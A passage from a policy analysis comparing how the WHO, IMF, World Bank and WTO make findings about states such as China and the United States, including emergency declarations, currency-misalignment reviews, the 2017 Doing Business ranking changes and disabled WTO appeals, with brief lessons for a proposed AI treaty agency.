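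Either way, the director-general makes the final decision and chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts. The declaration comes with advice to governments, for example on screening travellers. This advice expires after three months unless the director-general renews it.

None of this advice is binding, so a declaration belongs at level 3 on the scale of staff authority. In practice, though, a declaration carries more weight than ordinary advice. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments cited the declaration in emergency decrees and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful.

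### From the first report to the decision

| Outbreak | First report to the WHO | Decision | Days | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 11 February 2003 | Global alert, 12 March | 29 | Chinese secrecy |
| Influenza | 12 April 2009 | Emergency, 25 April | 13 | Identifying the virus |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | Emergency, 8 August | 138 | Reluctance at the WHO |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | Emergency, 30 January | 30 | Missing information, then a divided committee |
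| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | Emergency, 23 July | 77 | The committee's advice to wait |
| Ebola, Central Africa | 5 May 2026 | Emergency, 17 May | 12 | Identifying the virus |

In 2003 the WHO had no clear authority to issue alerts or travel advice about SARS, because the regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China reported 305 cases of the disease, then an unexplained pneumonia, in Guangdong province, where people had been falling ill since the previous November. But it did not let WHO experts visit Guangdong until April. The director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, and her staff issued a global alert once the disease had reached hospitals in Hong Kong and Hanoi. On 2 April they advised people to put off non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong.

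They also criticised China in public. On 16 April WHO experts in Beijing said that the city's military hospitals had patients who were missing from the official count of 37 cases. Four days later the government raised the count to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. The WHO was not solely responsible for this, because a retired army surgeon had already told journalists about the hidden patients. Its warnings upset other governments too. When it added Toronto to the list on 23 April, Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew the warning within a week.

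The 2005 regulations gave later directors-general the legal authority that Brundtland had lacked. They also required the formal consultation and the committee, neither of which she had needed.

Neither step caused much delay in 2009. Mexico confirmed an unusual respiratory outbreak on 12 April, and by 23 April laboratories had found the same new influenza virus in American and Mexican patients. Margaret Chan, then director-general, declared an emergency on 25 April, the day her committee first met.

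COVID-19 was harder because China released information slowly. A fact sheet, WHO (2020), says China reported the first cases on 31 December 2019, but the WHO later clarified that its own staff had found a notice on a Wuhan government website that day. They asked China about it on 1 January and heard back on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January, more than a week after a Chinese laboratory worked it out. It confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

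The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was almost evenly divided. Some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, with so few cases abroad. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, did not declare one. He flew to Beijing, called the committee back and made the declaration on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had 98 cases between them.

Governments then asked for an outside review. The summary of its report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), calls the notification and declaration procedures "much too slow". The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. If so, the committee's division accounted for eight of the 30 days, and finding out what was happening in Wuhan took most of the other 22. The panel also found that many countries did little in February,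 after the declaration, so declaring an emergency eight days earlier might not have changed much.

Britain and other European countries reported their mpox cases openly, so secrecy can't explain the delay in declaring an emergency. In June 2022 the committee advised that the outbreak was not yet an emergency, and Tedros followed its advice. By the time the committee met again on 21 July, known cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 16,000. Nine members still opposed a declaration and six supported one, but Tedros declared an emergency anyway. DW's *Monkeypox* (2022) reports that this was the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's agreement. Until then, he had typically endorsed his committees' recommendations, according to Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency*. He had the same legal power in June, so the delay seems to have come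 from habit rather than law.

Kupferschmidt explains in *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* that, in the WHO's view, a divided committee had given no advice and Tedros had therefore not rejected any. In January 2020 Tedros had treated a similar division as a reason to wait. Clare Wenham, a global health researcher, told Kupferschmidt that governments need to trust that the process is the same each time. The IAEA's Board was inconsistent about Iran and South Korea, and a single official applying a loosely worded test can evidently be inconsistent too.

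In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared an Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening a committee. According to his own remarks in WHO (2026), no director-general had done this before. But he had consulted both countries' health ministers, and Article 12 allows it when they agree. The committee met two days later and endorsed the decision, so acting without it had saved about two days.

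Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) reports that genetic evidence later indicated the outbreak had begun in February, and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. Staff received an alert about an unknown illness on 5 May, according to a notice on the outbreak (WHO, 2026). The standard Ebola test missed the virus, which belongs to a rarer species, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to a laboratory in Kinshasa, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO*. By August the outbreak had killed more than 2,000 people. A faster decision in Geneva could have shortened the delay of about three months by only a few days.

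The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 is the strongest counterexample to the argument that staff decide faster because they are less political. The Associated Press, citing internal emails, reported in 2015 that senior WHO officials had resisted declaring an emergency partly because it might anger the affected governments, hurt their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. A council of governments might have held back for the same reasons. Giving the decision to one official, the WHO's director-general, did not remove those pressures, because the director-general needs governments' money and cooperation.

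The six delays in the table average 50 days and their median is about 30, while the average wait for a council that meets quarterly would be about 45. This comparison slightly favors the council, because it leaves out the time the council would need to learn the facts, and six cases chosen for their importance are not a representative sample. The WHO's own council, the Executive Board, opened its next regular session on 3 February 2020, four days after the COVID-19 declaration. After the mpox declaration, the next regular session opened on 30 January 2023, 191 days later. The director-general's power is therefore valuable mainly when the next regular council meeting happens to be far off, and emergency council meetings could also solve that problem.

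### The advisers on pandemic influenza

The WHO declared an emergency quickly in 2009, but the declaration led to serious accusations of commercial influence. In June 2010 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, published a joint investigation. They reported that experts who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on stockpiling influenza drugs had done paid work for Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which made those drugs. The WHO had not disclosed these ties. It had also kept secret the names of almost everyone on the emergency committee, so outsiders could not check whether the members had similar ties.

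A lot of money depended on the committee's advice. Some governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if the WHO declared a pandemic. It did so on 11 June 2009, 47 days after it declared the emergency. The virus turned out to be milder than many had feared, and several countries had far more vaccine than they could use.

The WHO said it had withheld the members' names to protect them from outside pressure. In 2011, a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, the WHO's advice or decisions. But the committee criticised the WHO for keeping the names secret throughout the emergency and for its weak conflict-of-interest procedures.

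Fineberg's committee was not fully independent, because under the regulations the director-general appoints such committees, and this one was reviewing the director-general's own decisions. Its criticisms suggest that it was willing to embarrass the WHO. Still, it could rule out bribery more easily than the possibility that years of paid work had biased some experts slightly in favour of a drug. The investigation was also limited, because its evidence about payments mostly concerned the 2004 guidance and did not show that anyone had declared the 2009 emergency to sell medicine. Experts without any ties might easily have given the same advice in April 2009, when a new virus was spreading and there was little information about how deadly it was.

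The secrecy did more damage than the ties. If the WHO had published the committee members' names and interests in April 2009, critics could have objected to particular people while there was still time to replace them. The regulations now require the director-general to tell governments who sat on the committee as well as what it advised.

### What the WHO cannot demand from China

The director-general can declare an emergency in a country but has no right to send anyone there. Under Article 10, the WHO may ask a government to verify a report and may offer to help assess the situation on site. If the government refuses, the WHO can tell other countries what it knows. The WHO has no equivalent of the challenge inspection, which lets chemical weapons inspectors demand entry.

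This weakness may explain why the staff spoke so differently about China in 2020 than in 2003. Tedros repeatedly praised China's openness in January 2020, but the Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings that month in which WHO officials complained that China was not sharing enough data. They apparently believed that they would lose the little access they had if they criticized China publicly. METR's researchers described a similar worry about OpenAI. Brundtland had been more outspoken with less legal authority, but she had already announced that she would not seek a second term, whereas Tedros could stand again in 2022. The independent panel wanted future directors-general to serve a single seven-year term instead of a renewable five-year term. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* describes the longer term as a way to protect the office from political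 influence.

The search for the origin of COVID-19 shows how little the WHO can do when a government refuses to cooperate. An international team reached Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases. China gave it summaries but not the full records of 174 early patients. In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase with audits of Wuhan's laboratories, and China rejected the plan. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the laboratories' work and safety. The group thought the available evidence favoured a natural spread from animals but could not rule out a laboratory accident.

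If the WHO had had a legal right to the records, China's refusal to share them would have been a clear violation, though China might have withheld them anyway. The panel recommended giving the WHO power to investigate on the ground at short notice, but governments chose not to do so. The amendments that took effect in September 2025 give the WHO no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries.

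An AI agency with only the WHO's powers could announce that something dangerous had happened at a laboratory, but it would depend on the laboratory's government for the logs it needed to find out why. It would probably also become reluctant to criticize that government.

### An emergency without a culprit

Declaring an emergency does not accuse anyone of breaking a rule. The test in Article 12 is how dangerous an event is, and a government that has reported promptly and followed the rules can still have an emergency on its territory. In the formal announcement of the 2026 declaration, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness". If the same statement had found them in breach, he could hardly have thanked them, and they would have had less reason to agree to the declaration.

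The regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency, and then to keep supplying information. But no official or council has the job of ruling that a government has failed to do so. The amendments created a committee of all the parties to help countries carry out the rules, and its mandate describes it as "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". A dispute between two countries goes to negotiation, or to arbitration if both accept it. A dispute between the WHO and a country goes to the World Health Assembly, where every member has a vote. The WHO has never formally found that China violated the regulations over COVID-19, and its staff had no clear authority to do so.

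Reporting an emergency can harm a country even when no one blames it. The WHO advised against closing borders over Ebola in 2026, but Völkerrechtsblog reports that within days the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries. Such measures give governments a reason to hide future outbreaks.

The WHO's experience therefore only indirectly supports letting an AI agency's staff decide who has broken the rules. It does support letting the agency's director-general declare an incident dangerous before anyone has decided who was at fault.

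### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. In the order, he said that the WHO had mishandled COVID-19, failed to reform, given in to political influence from its members, and demanded unfair payments from the United States while China contributed nearly 90% less.

The complaint about China's influence had some basis in the WHO's public praise of Beijing in early 2020. The complaint about money was weaker, because most American funding was voluntary. The two countries' compulsory dues were much closer, at 22% of the total for the United States and about 15% for China.

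The United States separately rejected the amended regulations on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio argued that the amendments were vague, put political ideas such as solidarity ahead of effective action, and could let the WHO influence American health policy. The Ugandan newspaper New Vision reports that eleven countries rejected the amendments in all, and that the WHO has no authority to compel countries to act. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about indirect pressure, since courts and officials do rely on the WHO's declarations, but they already did so under the old rules.

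Other causes probably mattered at least as much. Trump first gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020, an election year in which he was heavily criticised for his handling of the pandemic. Many of his supporters associated the WHO with lockdowns and vaccine mandates, though national and state governments had imposed those. He ordered the second withdrawal in January 2025, on the same day as one from the Paris climate agreement, so the decision was part of a wider retreat from international organisations. It is unclear how much each cause contributed, but together they make it unlikely that a better-run WHO would have kept the United States as a member.

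The United States also asked for opposite things in its two official explanations. According to the withdrawal order, the WHO was too weak to stand up to a powerful member, but when the United States rejected the amendments, it treated even modest coordination by the WHO as a threat to sovereignty. An organisation that could have forced China to open its laboratories in 2020 could have made the same demand of the United States. Washington wanted the WHO's staff to be independent of Beijing, but it has not offered to accept that kind of authority over itself.

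Völkerrechtsblog reports that the WHO has had to cut programmes since losing its largest contributor, including some in Congo and Uganda. Critics disagree about how much this contributed to the late discovery of Ebola in 2026. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) notes that some blame American aid cuts for weaker disease surveillance, while others say the WHO was slow to share what it knew.

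## The IMF, the World Bank and findings about China

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank regularly publish judgements about member countries, and China is one of the largest shareholders in both. From 2007, IMF staff were supposed to say whether China's currency was at the wrong level, and China then went almost three years without a completed review. In 2017, World Bank staff calculated an unfavourable ranking for China and changed it before publication.

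### What "fundamentally misaligned" meant

IMF staff normally review each member's economy every year and report to an executive board of 25 directors, who represent the member states. The IMF's founding treaty forbids members to manipulate exchange rates for an unfair competitive advantage. A cheap currency makes a country's exports cheaper abroad, and by 2005 many American politicians believed that China was holding down its currency, the renminbi, to gain such an advantage. Timothy Adams, a US Treasury official, warned that year that the IMF looked "asleep at the wheel". Mark Sobel, a former Treasury official, agrees in OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026) that the IMF was failing to do its job.

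The staff had been cautious. In 2004 they wrote that it was hard to find persuasive evidence that the renminbi was substantially undervalued, although other parts of the same report made clear that it was undervalued, according to a later IMF speech. They became firmer before the rules changed. One review, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *IMF China*, said that the currency had long been out of line with most of the factors that should determine its value.

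On 15 June 2007 the board adopted new rules for the reviews. A government would count as manipulating its currency if its policies targeted and affected the exchange rate in order to secure a "fundamental exchange rate misalignment" that raised its net exports. Stedman (2017) explains in *IMF Exchange Rate Policy Advice*, a report from the IMF's evaluation office, that the staff now had to say explicitly when a currency was fundamentally misaligned. The misalignment had to be significant, persistent and beyond any reasonable doubt.

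The label alone would have been a factual finding, level 3 on the scale of staff authority. A finding of breach also required a judgement about the government's purpose, which no economic model can measure. Few people doubted that the rule was aimed at China. Paul Blustein's *A Flop and a Debacle*, a study based on thousands of pages of confidential documents, calls China the most prominent example of the countries the rule was supposed to prod. The Third World Network reported that many developing countries thought the United States was behind the rule. They won a clause giving members "the benefit of any reasonable doubt", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Heated exchanges over exchange rates* (2007).

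China also had reason to worry about how Washington would use the label. The Cato Institute's *IMF's Fuzzy New Principle* noted that four US senators had proposed a bill to allow extra duties on goods from countries with "fundamentally misaligned" currencies. A finding by IMF staff that used the same words would have been very useful to the bill's supporters.

### Five estimates of one currency

Nobody can observe the right exchange rate, so the IMF's economists infer it from the current account, which is roughly what a country earns abroad from trade and investment minus what it pays out. They first estimate a normal balance for a country with that age structure, income level and so on. They then compare it with the actual balance, adjusted for the business cycle, and calculate how far the currency would have to move to close the gap:

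undervaluation ≈ (adjusted surplus − norm) / ε,

where ε is the fall in the surplus, as a percentage of GDP, when the currency rises by 1%. For China in 2025, IMF (2026) gives an adjusted surplus of 3.6% of GDP, a norm of 0.6% and an ε of 0.14. The renminbi therefore comes out about 21% too cheap.

| Estimate of the renminbi's level in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| IMF staff, February 2026 | About 16% undervalued |
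| IMF staff, July 2026 | 21.3% undervalued (range 17.3–25.3%) |
| IMF exchange-rate model, "index" version | 0.5% overvalued |
| IMF exchange-rate model, "level" version | 2.7% undervalued |
| Brad Setser, Council on Foreign Relations | 30% undervalued |

The February figure, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *IMF Says China's Economic Policies Burden Global Economy*, covers the same year as the July figure. Between the two, the staff raised their estimate of the adjusted surplus from 3.2% to 3.6% of GDP and lowered the norm from 0.9% to 0.6%. The lower norm alone added about two percentage points to the estimated undervaluation. *The Renminbi Appears to be Undervalued by 30 Percent* (Setser, 2026) uses the IMF's method but argues that China's official statistics understate its surplus.

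The two exchange-rate models estimate the currency's proper level directly, rather than deriving it from the current account, and both put the currency close to that level. Both results lie far outside the staff's published range, which allows for error in measuring the gap but not for the choice of method. Margins of error in AI tests have the same weakness.

Economists disagreed just as widely before the 2007 decision. In 2005 Steven Dunaway and Xiangming Li, two IMF economists, surveyed studies that put the undervaluation anywhere from zero to nearly 50%. The new rules gave a government the benefit of any reasonable doubt, and any government with competent economists could have raised one. An AI treaty could prevent some of this disagreement by naming its test method in advance, so that an accused state could not choose another method that gave it a better result. The treaty would still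 be open to disputes like Setser's, which is about data that China's own agencies supply.

### The reviews China missed

China could stop the staff's report from reaching the board, so it did not have to win the argument about models. It blocked its annual review from 2007, according to City AM's *IMF to begin discussions on its delayed review of China’s economy*, and saw the new rules as an American ploy to recruit the IMF to the US campaign for a stronger renminbi. In 2007, the first year without a review, China's current account surplus was about 10% of GDP, far larger than it is now.

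The IMF gave way on 22 June 2009, when its paper *The 2007 Surveillance Decision* (2009) told staff that they no longer had to use the term "fundamental misalignment". The paper said that governments facing the label had argued with staff so intensely that both sides neglected broader economic policy, and that "fear of labeling" might even have made some reports less candid. Because the estimates were uncertain, staff had also given governments the benefit of the doubt in practice. Findings that a country had broken the principles would now be reserved for "the most egregious cases".

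A staff team had finished its discussions in China 12 days earlier, and the board completed the review in July, almost three years after the previous one. City AM reported that many people saw the change as an attempt to mend relations with Beijing. The IMF also needed money to lend during the financial crisis, and in June 2009 China said it intended to buy up to $50 billion of IMF notes. There is no public evidence that the IMF made the change in exchange for the money, but it is hard for staff to insist on a label that a member hates when they need that member's money.

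China clearly got what it wanted on the label, but the staff may not have lost much by dropping it. In the 2010 review they wrote that the renminbi was substantially below the level consistent with economic fundamentals, which was nearly the same judgement in plainer words. By insisting on a special term, the IMF had lost two annual reports in which the staff could have made the same point.

The evaluation office criticized the IMF both before and after this episode. In 2007 it found that the IMF had been "not as effective as it needed to be" on exchange rates between 1999 and 2005. The staff replied that some of the office's expectations were unrealistic (IMF's *Staff Response to the Evaluation of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2007)). Ten years later, Stedman concluded that the 2007 decision had not produced a consensus and that attempts to apply the label had hindered the reviews.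 The board had replaced that decision in 2012 with one that covers all policies that affect a country's external balance. Members have widely accepted the new approach, though some still question the models and whether the staff treat countries equally.

An AI treaty could make delay much less rewarding by requiring the staff to publish on a fixed date, using whatever evidence they had, and to list what the government had refused to provide. The IMF's economists could have written a useful report on China in 2008 largely from public statistics. An AI agency would have less evidence available, since a laboratory's records are private, but its report would at least note any missing logs.

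### How China moved from 85th to 78th

*Doing Business* was an annual World Bank report that ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. China was 78th in the 2017 edition, and from May 2017 its officials complained that the ranking ignored their reforms. The Bank's managers had a strong reason to listen, because they were asking member governments for more capital and China was worried about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares.

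The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former Bank employees. They reported their findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

| October 2017 | What happened | China's rank |
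|---|---|---|
| 11th | Staff send the final rankings to the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim | 85 |
| 16th | The report's managers approve it for printing | 85 |
| 17th–18th | Kim's aides ask for a version that adds Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 |
| 18th | The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rules out using Hong Kong for political reasons and asks about counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | No new rank, because the method would also raise other countries |
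| 19th | The report's managers change three data points | 78 |
| 31st | The Bank publishes the report | 78 |

The managers looked for data where a "reasonable question" could justify a change. They gave China more credit for a law on secured loans, partly because experts disagreed about its effect and partly because the law was unique to China, so the change would not affect any other country's score. They also altered figures on starting a business and paying taxes. Together the changes added almost one point to China's score, enough to raise China seven places.

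Investigators could easily have spotted an invented number, but it is much harder to show that a judgement call is wrong when experts already disagree. WilmerHale did not try to establish what China's rank should have been. A manager at an AI agency who wanted a model to score lower could tell the evaluators to give it less help.

A council could not have corrected the ranking unless it knew about the first version. With Georgieva's approval, two Bank employees asked China's director on the board how the Chinese government would react to a drop in the ranking, and he said it would not be pleased. The other directors seem to have received only the finished report.

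### How the changes came to light

Employees did not challenge the changes at the time because they thought the orders came from the top of the Bank. Many also feared Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report. He was advising Georgieva at the time and later ran the department responsible for the report. Some employees had short-term contracts and would have struggled to stay in the United States without them. They raised their concerns with the department's management only after Djankov had left.

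In August 2020, almost three years after the 2018 edition appeared, the World Bank paused *Doing Business* and ordered an audit (*Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement*, 2020). An internal review in December identified the changed data. The Bank released WilmerHale's findings on 16 September 2021 and ended the report the same day. Its successor, *Business Ready*, appeared in 2024 without an overall ranking.

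The people at the centre of the case disputed the findings. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's ranking for an instruction to improve it, and WilmerHale found no proof that he had directly ordered improper changes. Djankov said he had no role in revising the report, but the investigators found an email in which he praised the changes and told the team to publish. Georgieva denied bringing Djankov in and said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021). By then she was head of the IMF, whose board reviewed the case and said in October 2021 that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role.

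Machen and colleagues said they were not implying that Chinese officials had behaved inappropriately. Governments often lobbied the Bank about their rankings. On their account, managers who needed China's support guessed what would please it and improved its ranking, without China having threatened anyone.

Managers can also make a result harsher. For the 2020 edition, Djankov told the team not to count three reforms in Azerbaijan because he suspected the government of influencing the people who supplied the data. The team had checked most of the reforms and thought they were genuine. Djankov was able to defend the decision partly because the Bank had few written rules for such cases.

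WilmerHale recommended written procedures, regular outside audits and keeping rankings within the team until they were final. An AI agency could go further by having its evaluators send every council member a sealed copy of their results before the director-general saw them. The director-general could still correct a real mistake but would have to explain the change to governments that had both versions.

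### Plainer criticism in 2026

The IMF's staff have recently been much blunter about China, with Georgieva still in charge. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), their annual review published in February 2026, said that China's imbalances had "adverse spillovers to trading partners". The Asia Business Daily reports that Bloomberg found the term "external imbalances" more than ten times in the review and not at all in the 2024 edition. China agreed to publication, and its director on the IMF's board attached a reply arguing that the IMF's model leaves out capital flows and cannot fully reflect each country's circumstances.

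In July the IMF's *2026 External Sector Report* named China and the United States as the main drivers of excess imbalances. It estimated the renminbi's undervaluation at more than double the previous year's 8.5%. The head of the IMF's Asia department repeated the new figure in October and said that China's latest stimulus fell far short of what was needed.

The staff could say this partly because the report doesn't single China out. It assesses 30 economies by the same method and, as OMFIF notes, finds the dollar about 20% overvalued. The IMF still labels countries, but now it places each one's position on a scale from "substantially weaker" to "substantially stronger" than it should be. China's is "stronger". Setser's figures would put the current account gap at about 4.2% of GDP, just over the line for "substantially stronger", although the staff also consider other evidence. A government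 can probably accept moving one step on a scale more easily than being the only country to receive a special label.

The staff also blamed weak spending and low inflation in China rather than manipulation, which gave Beijing something to agree with. China's central bank has emphasised that the IMF's priority is for China to expand domestic demand, not simply to let the renminbi rise, according to CFi.CN's *IMF警告：中国刺激力度不足 人民币实际低估超21%* (2026).

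Criticism of China is weak evidence of independence, however, because the IMF's largest shareholder, the United States, wanted it. In April 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly urged the IMF to criticize China's policies. The staff's treatment of the United States is more informative, and it is mixed. They said that past trade barriers had had no clear effect on countries' overall balances (IMF's *Global Imbalances Highlight Reform Needs*), which is awkward for a US government that relies on tariffs. But Sobel thinks they were too soft on America's "reckless" budget deficits, and his complaint deserves some weight because he is a former US official.

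In October 2026 China's central bank objected that no well-established method exists for finding the right exchange rate, and that citing such estimates as "official evidence" of undervaluation misuses them (Yicai Global's *PBOC's View on the RMB Exchange Rate* (2026)). In the same statement it promised to start reporting its currency operations to the IMF in 2027. China disputed the estimate but kept cooperating, whereas in 2007 it had refused to cooperate. Cooperating carried little risk because the estimate triggers no penalty. If duties followed automatically once the gap reached 3% of GDP, China would have a strong reason to block its review again. An AI treaty would attach consequences to the staff's measurements, so the staff should expect the kind of resistance the IMF met in 2007.

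## Rulings against the United States at the WTO and Russia at ICAO

China avoided an IMF finding about its currency by delaying its annual reviews, but it cannot do this at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where panels have found both China and the United States in breach of trade rules many times. The panellists are neither permanent staff nor a council of governments, although the staff do much of the work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, leaves such rulings to a council of governments, which found against Russia in 2025.

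### How a trade dispute becomes a ruling

Only a government can start a WTO case. It must first hold talks with the government it accuses. If the talks fail, it can ask for a panel of three people, usually current or former trade diplomats, who hear both sides and decide whether there was a violation.

| Step | Who acts | Can the accused state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | All members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body | Only the first time the complainant asks |
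| Choosing panellists | The two sides, or the director-general if they can't agree | No |
| Panel ruling | Three panellists, with help from WTO staff | No |
| Appeal | Three of the Appellate Body's seven members | Yes, since December 2019, by appealing to a body that can't hear the case |
| Adoption | All members, unless every one of them agrees to reject the ruling | No |
| Retaliation | Arbitrators set the amount, and members approve it unless all object | No |

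Before 1995, a trade ruling took effect only if every member agreed, so the losing country could block it. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The superintelligence draft follows the pre-1995 rule. Under the WTO's rule, the United States or China could stop the council from rejecting a finding against the other, but someone other than the council would have to write the finding first.

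The accused state can still cause some delay. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States can object only once, so Brazil can get its panel at a later meeting. The two sides in a dispute can also agree to postpone a ruling's adoption while they negotiate, as China and Türkiye have done with a ruling on electric cars.

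If the loser doesn't comply within a reasonable time, often about a year, the winner can ask permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods by an amount that matches the harm. The EU gained permission to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. The loser normally pays nothing for the harm it did before the deadline, so a state can break a trade rule for about three years without penalty. That would be far too long for an AI treaty, because a training run can finish in a few months.

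### Rare earths and steel

In March 2012 the United States, the EU and Japan complained to the WTO about China's limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. At the time, China produced more than 90% of the world's supply. It argued that its export duties and quotas protected the environment and conserved a scarce resource. A WTO panel ruled against China in March 2014, partly because the quotas limited foreign buyers without similarly limiting Chinese ones, and the Appellate Body upheld the result that August. China ended the quotas in January 2015 and the duties by May.

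China gave up relatively little by complying, since smuggling and new mines abroad had already weakened its export limits. In April 2025 it again restricted exports of several rare earths, this time by requiring licences, which it justified on national security grounds.

The United States had made the same argument about steel. In March 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25% on imported steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that dependence on imports threatened national security. WTO rules let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argued that this wording leaves the whole decision to the member. In December 2022, panels in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye disagreed. They held that a panel may check whether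 there is an emergency, and that a worldwide glut of steel was not one.

The Biden administration rejected the rulings, kept the tariffs and appealed in January 2023 to an Appellate Body that had stopped working three years earlier. President Trump raised both tariffs to 50% in June 2025.

The United States had complied in an earlier steel case. When the Appellate Body ruled against another set of American steel tariffs in November 2003, President George W. Bush lifted them within a month. The EU had been preparing duties on about $2 billion of American exports, many from states that mattered in the next election. Antigua and Barbuda had no such leverage after it won a case about online gambling. Arbitrators allowed it $21 million a year in retaliation, and the United States still did not comply. A great power seems most likely to comply with a ruling when the winning country can retaliate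 effectively.

Governments would raise the security argument in almost every serious case under an AI treaty. If the treaty copied the WTO's security exception, a government could justify any illegal training run by saying it considered the run necessary for its defence. Drafters who wanted rulings to have effect would have to leave out the exception or specify who decides whether it applies, and the United States might then refuse to sign.

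The overall record is better than the steel case suggests. In 2007 Bruce Wilson, who then ran the WTO's legal division, found that about 90% of rulings had identified a violation and that the losers had complied in most cases. His job gave him an interest in a good result, and the share of violations is high partly because governments choose to bring strong cases. But the agenda for October 2026 listed eight rulings that members had still not carried out, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026). One of them, on American duties on Japanese steel, dates from 2001.

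### How Washington stopped the appeals

The United States disabled the Appellate Body without leaving the WTO or winning a vote. The body's members serve four-year terms, and all WTO members must agree on each appointment. The Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean member in 2016 because it objected to his rulings. The Trump administration then blocked every new appointment. The terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, which left the body without the three members it needs to hear an appeal.

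A WTO ruling can't take effect until any appeal is over, so a government that loses can appeal to the empty Appellate Body and leave the case there indefinitely. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this again in February 2026 with a ruling against some of its tax credits, and blocked new appointments to the body for the 95th time at the same meeting.

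Washington set out its reasons in the US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). It complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let its members finish cases after their terms had ended, reviewed panels' findings of fact, treated its own past rulings as binding and added obligations that governments had never accepted.

One of the most bitter disputes was over "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on goods that a foreign company sells too cheaply. Suppose a company charges $100 for a product at home and exports one for $90 and another for $110, so its average price abroad is also $100. American officials counted the $10 shortfall on the first sale and treated the second as zero. This gave a margin of $10 on $200 of exports, or 5%, which justified a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method, though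 the treaty doesn't clearly ban it and several panels had accepted it. The dispute was over how to interpret the word "dumping", since both sides agreed on every price.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, defenders of the Appellate Body blamed vague treaty language, a lack of resources and the practical limits of settling disputes between states. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) was much angrier. It called the US Trade Representative's report "sophomoric" and pointed out that the United States had lost more cases than any other country.

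The complaint about deadlines was correct, because the rules limited appeals to 90 days. The complaint about new obligations was at least arguable in the case of zeroing. But these faults called for clearer rules and more staff, so Washington's decision to disable the body completely suggests it also wanted to escape rulings it disliked.

In November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States refused again. It said it had identified 56 examples of the body departing from the rules between 2000 and 2019. Members are discussing whether to make panel rulings final, but on 27 October the United States objected even to the chair summarising members' views. The wider negotiations on WTO reform aim for some kind of result at a ministerial meeting in 2028, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects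 of agreement* (2026).

Under an arrangement that began in 2020, some WTO members promise to send appeals to arbitrators instead of the empty Appellate Body. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* lists China and the EU among the arrangement's original members. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled against China in a case the EU had brought over Chinese court orders in patent disputes. China had thus agreed in advance to binding appeals that it could lose, which the United States will not do at present, though a patent case has much lower stakes than a case about AI would.

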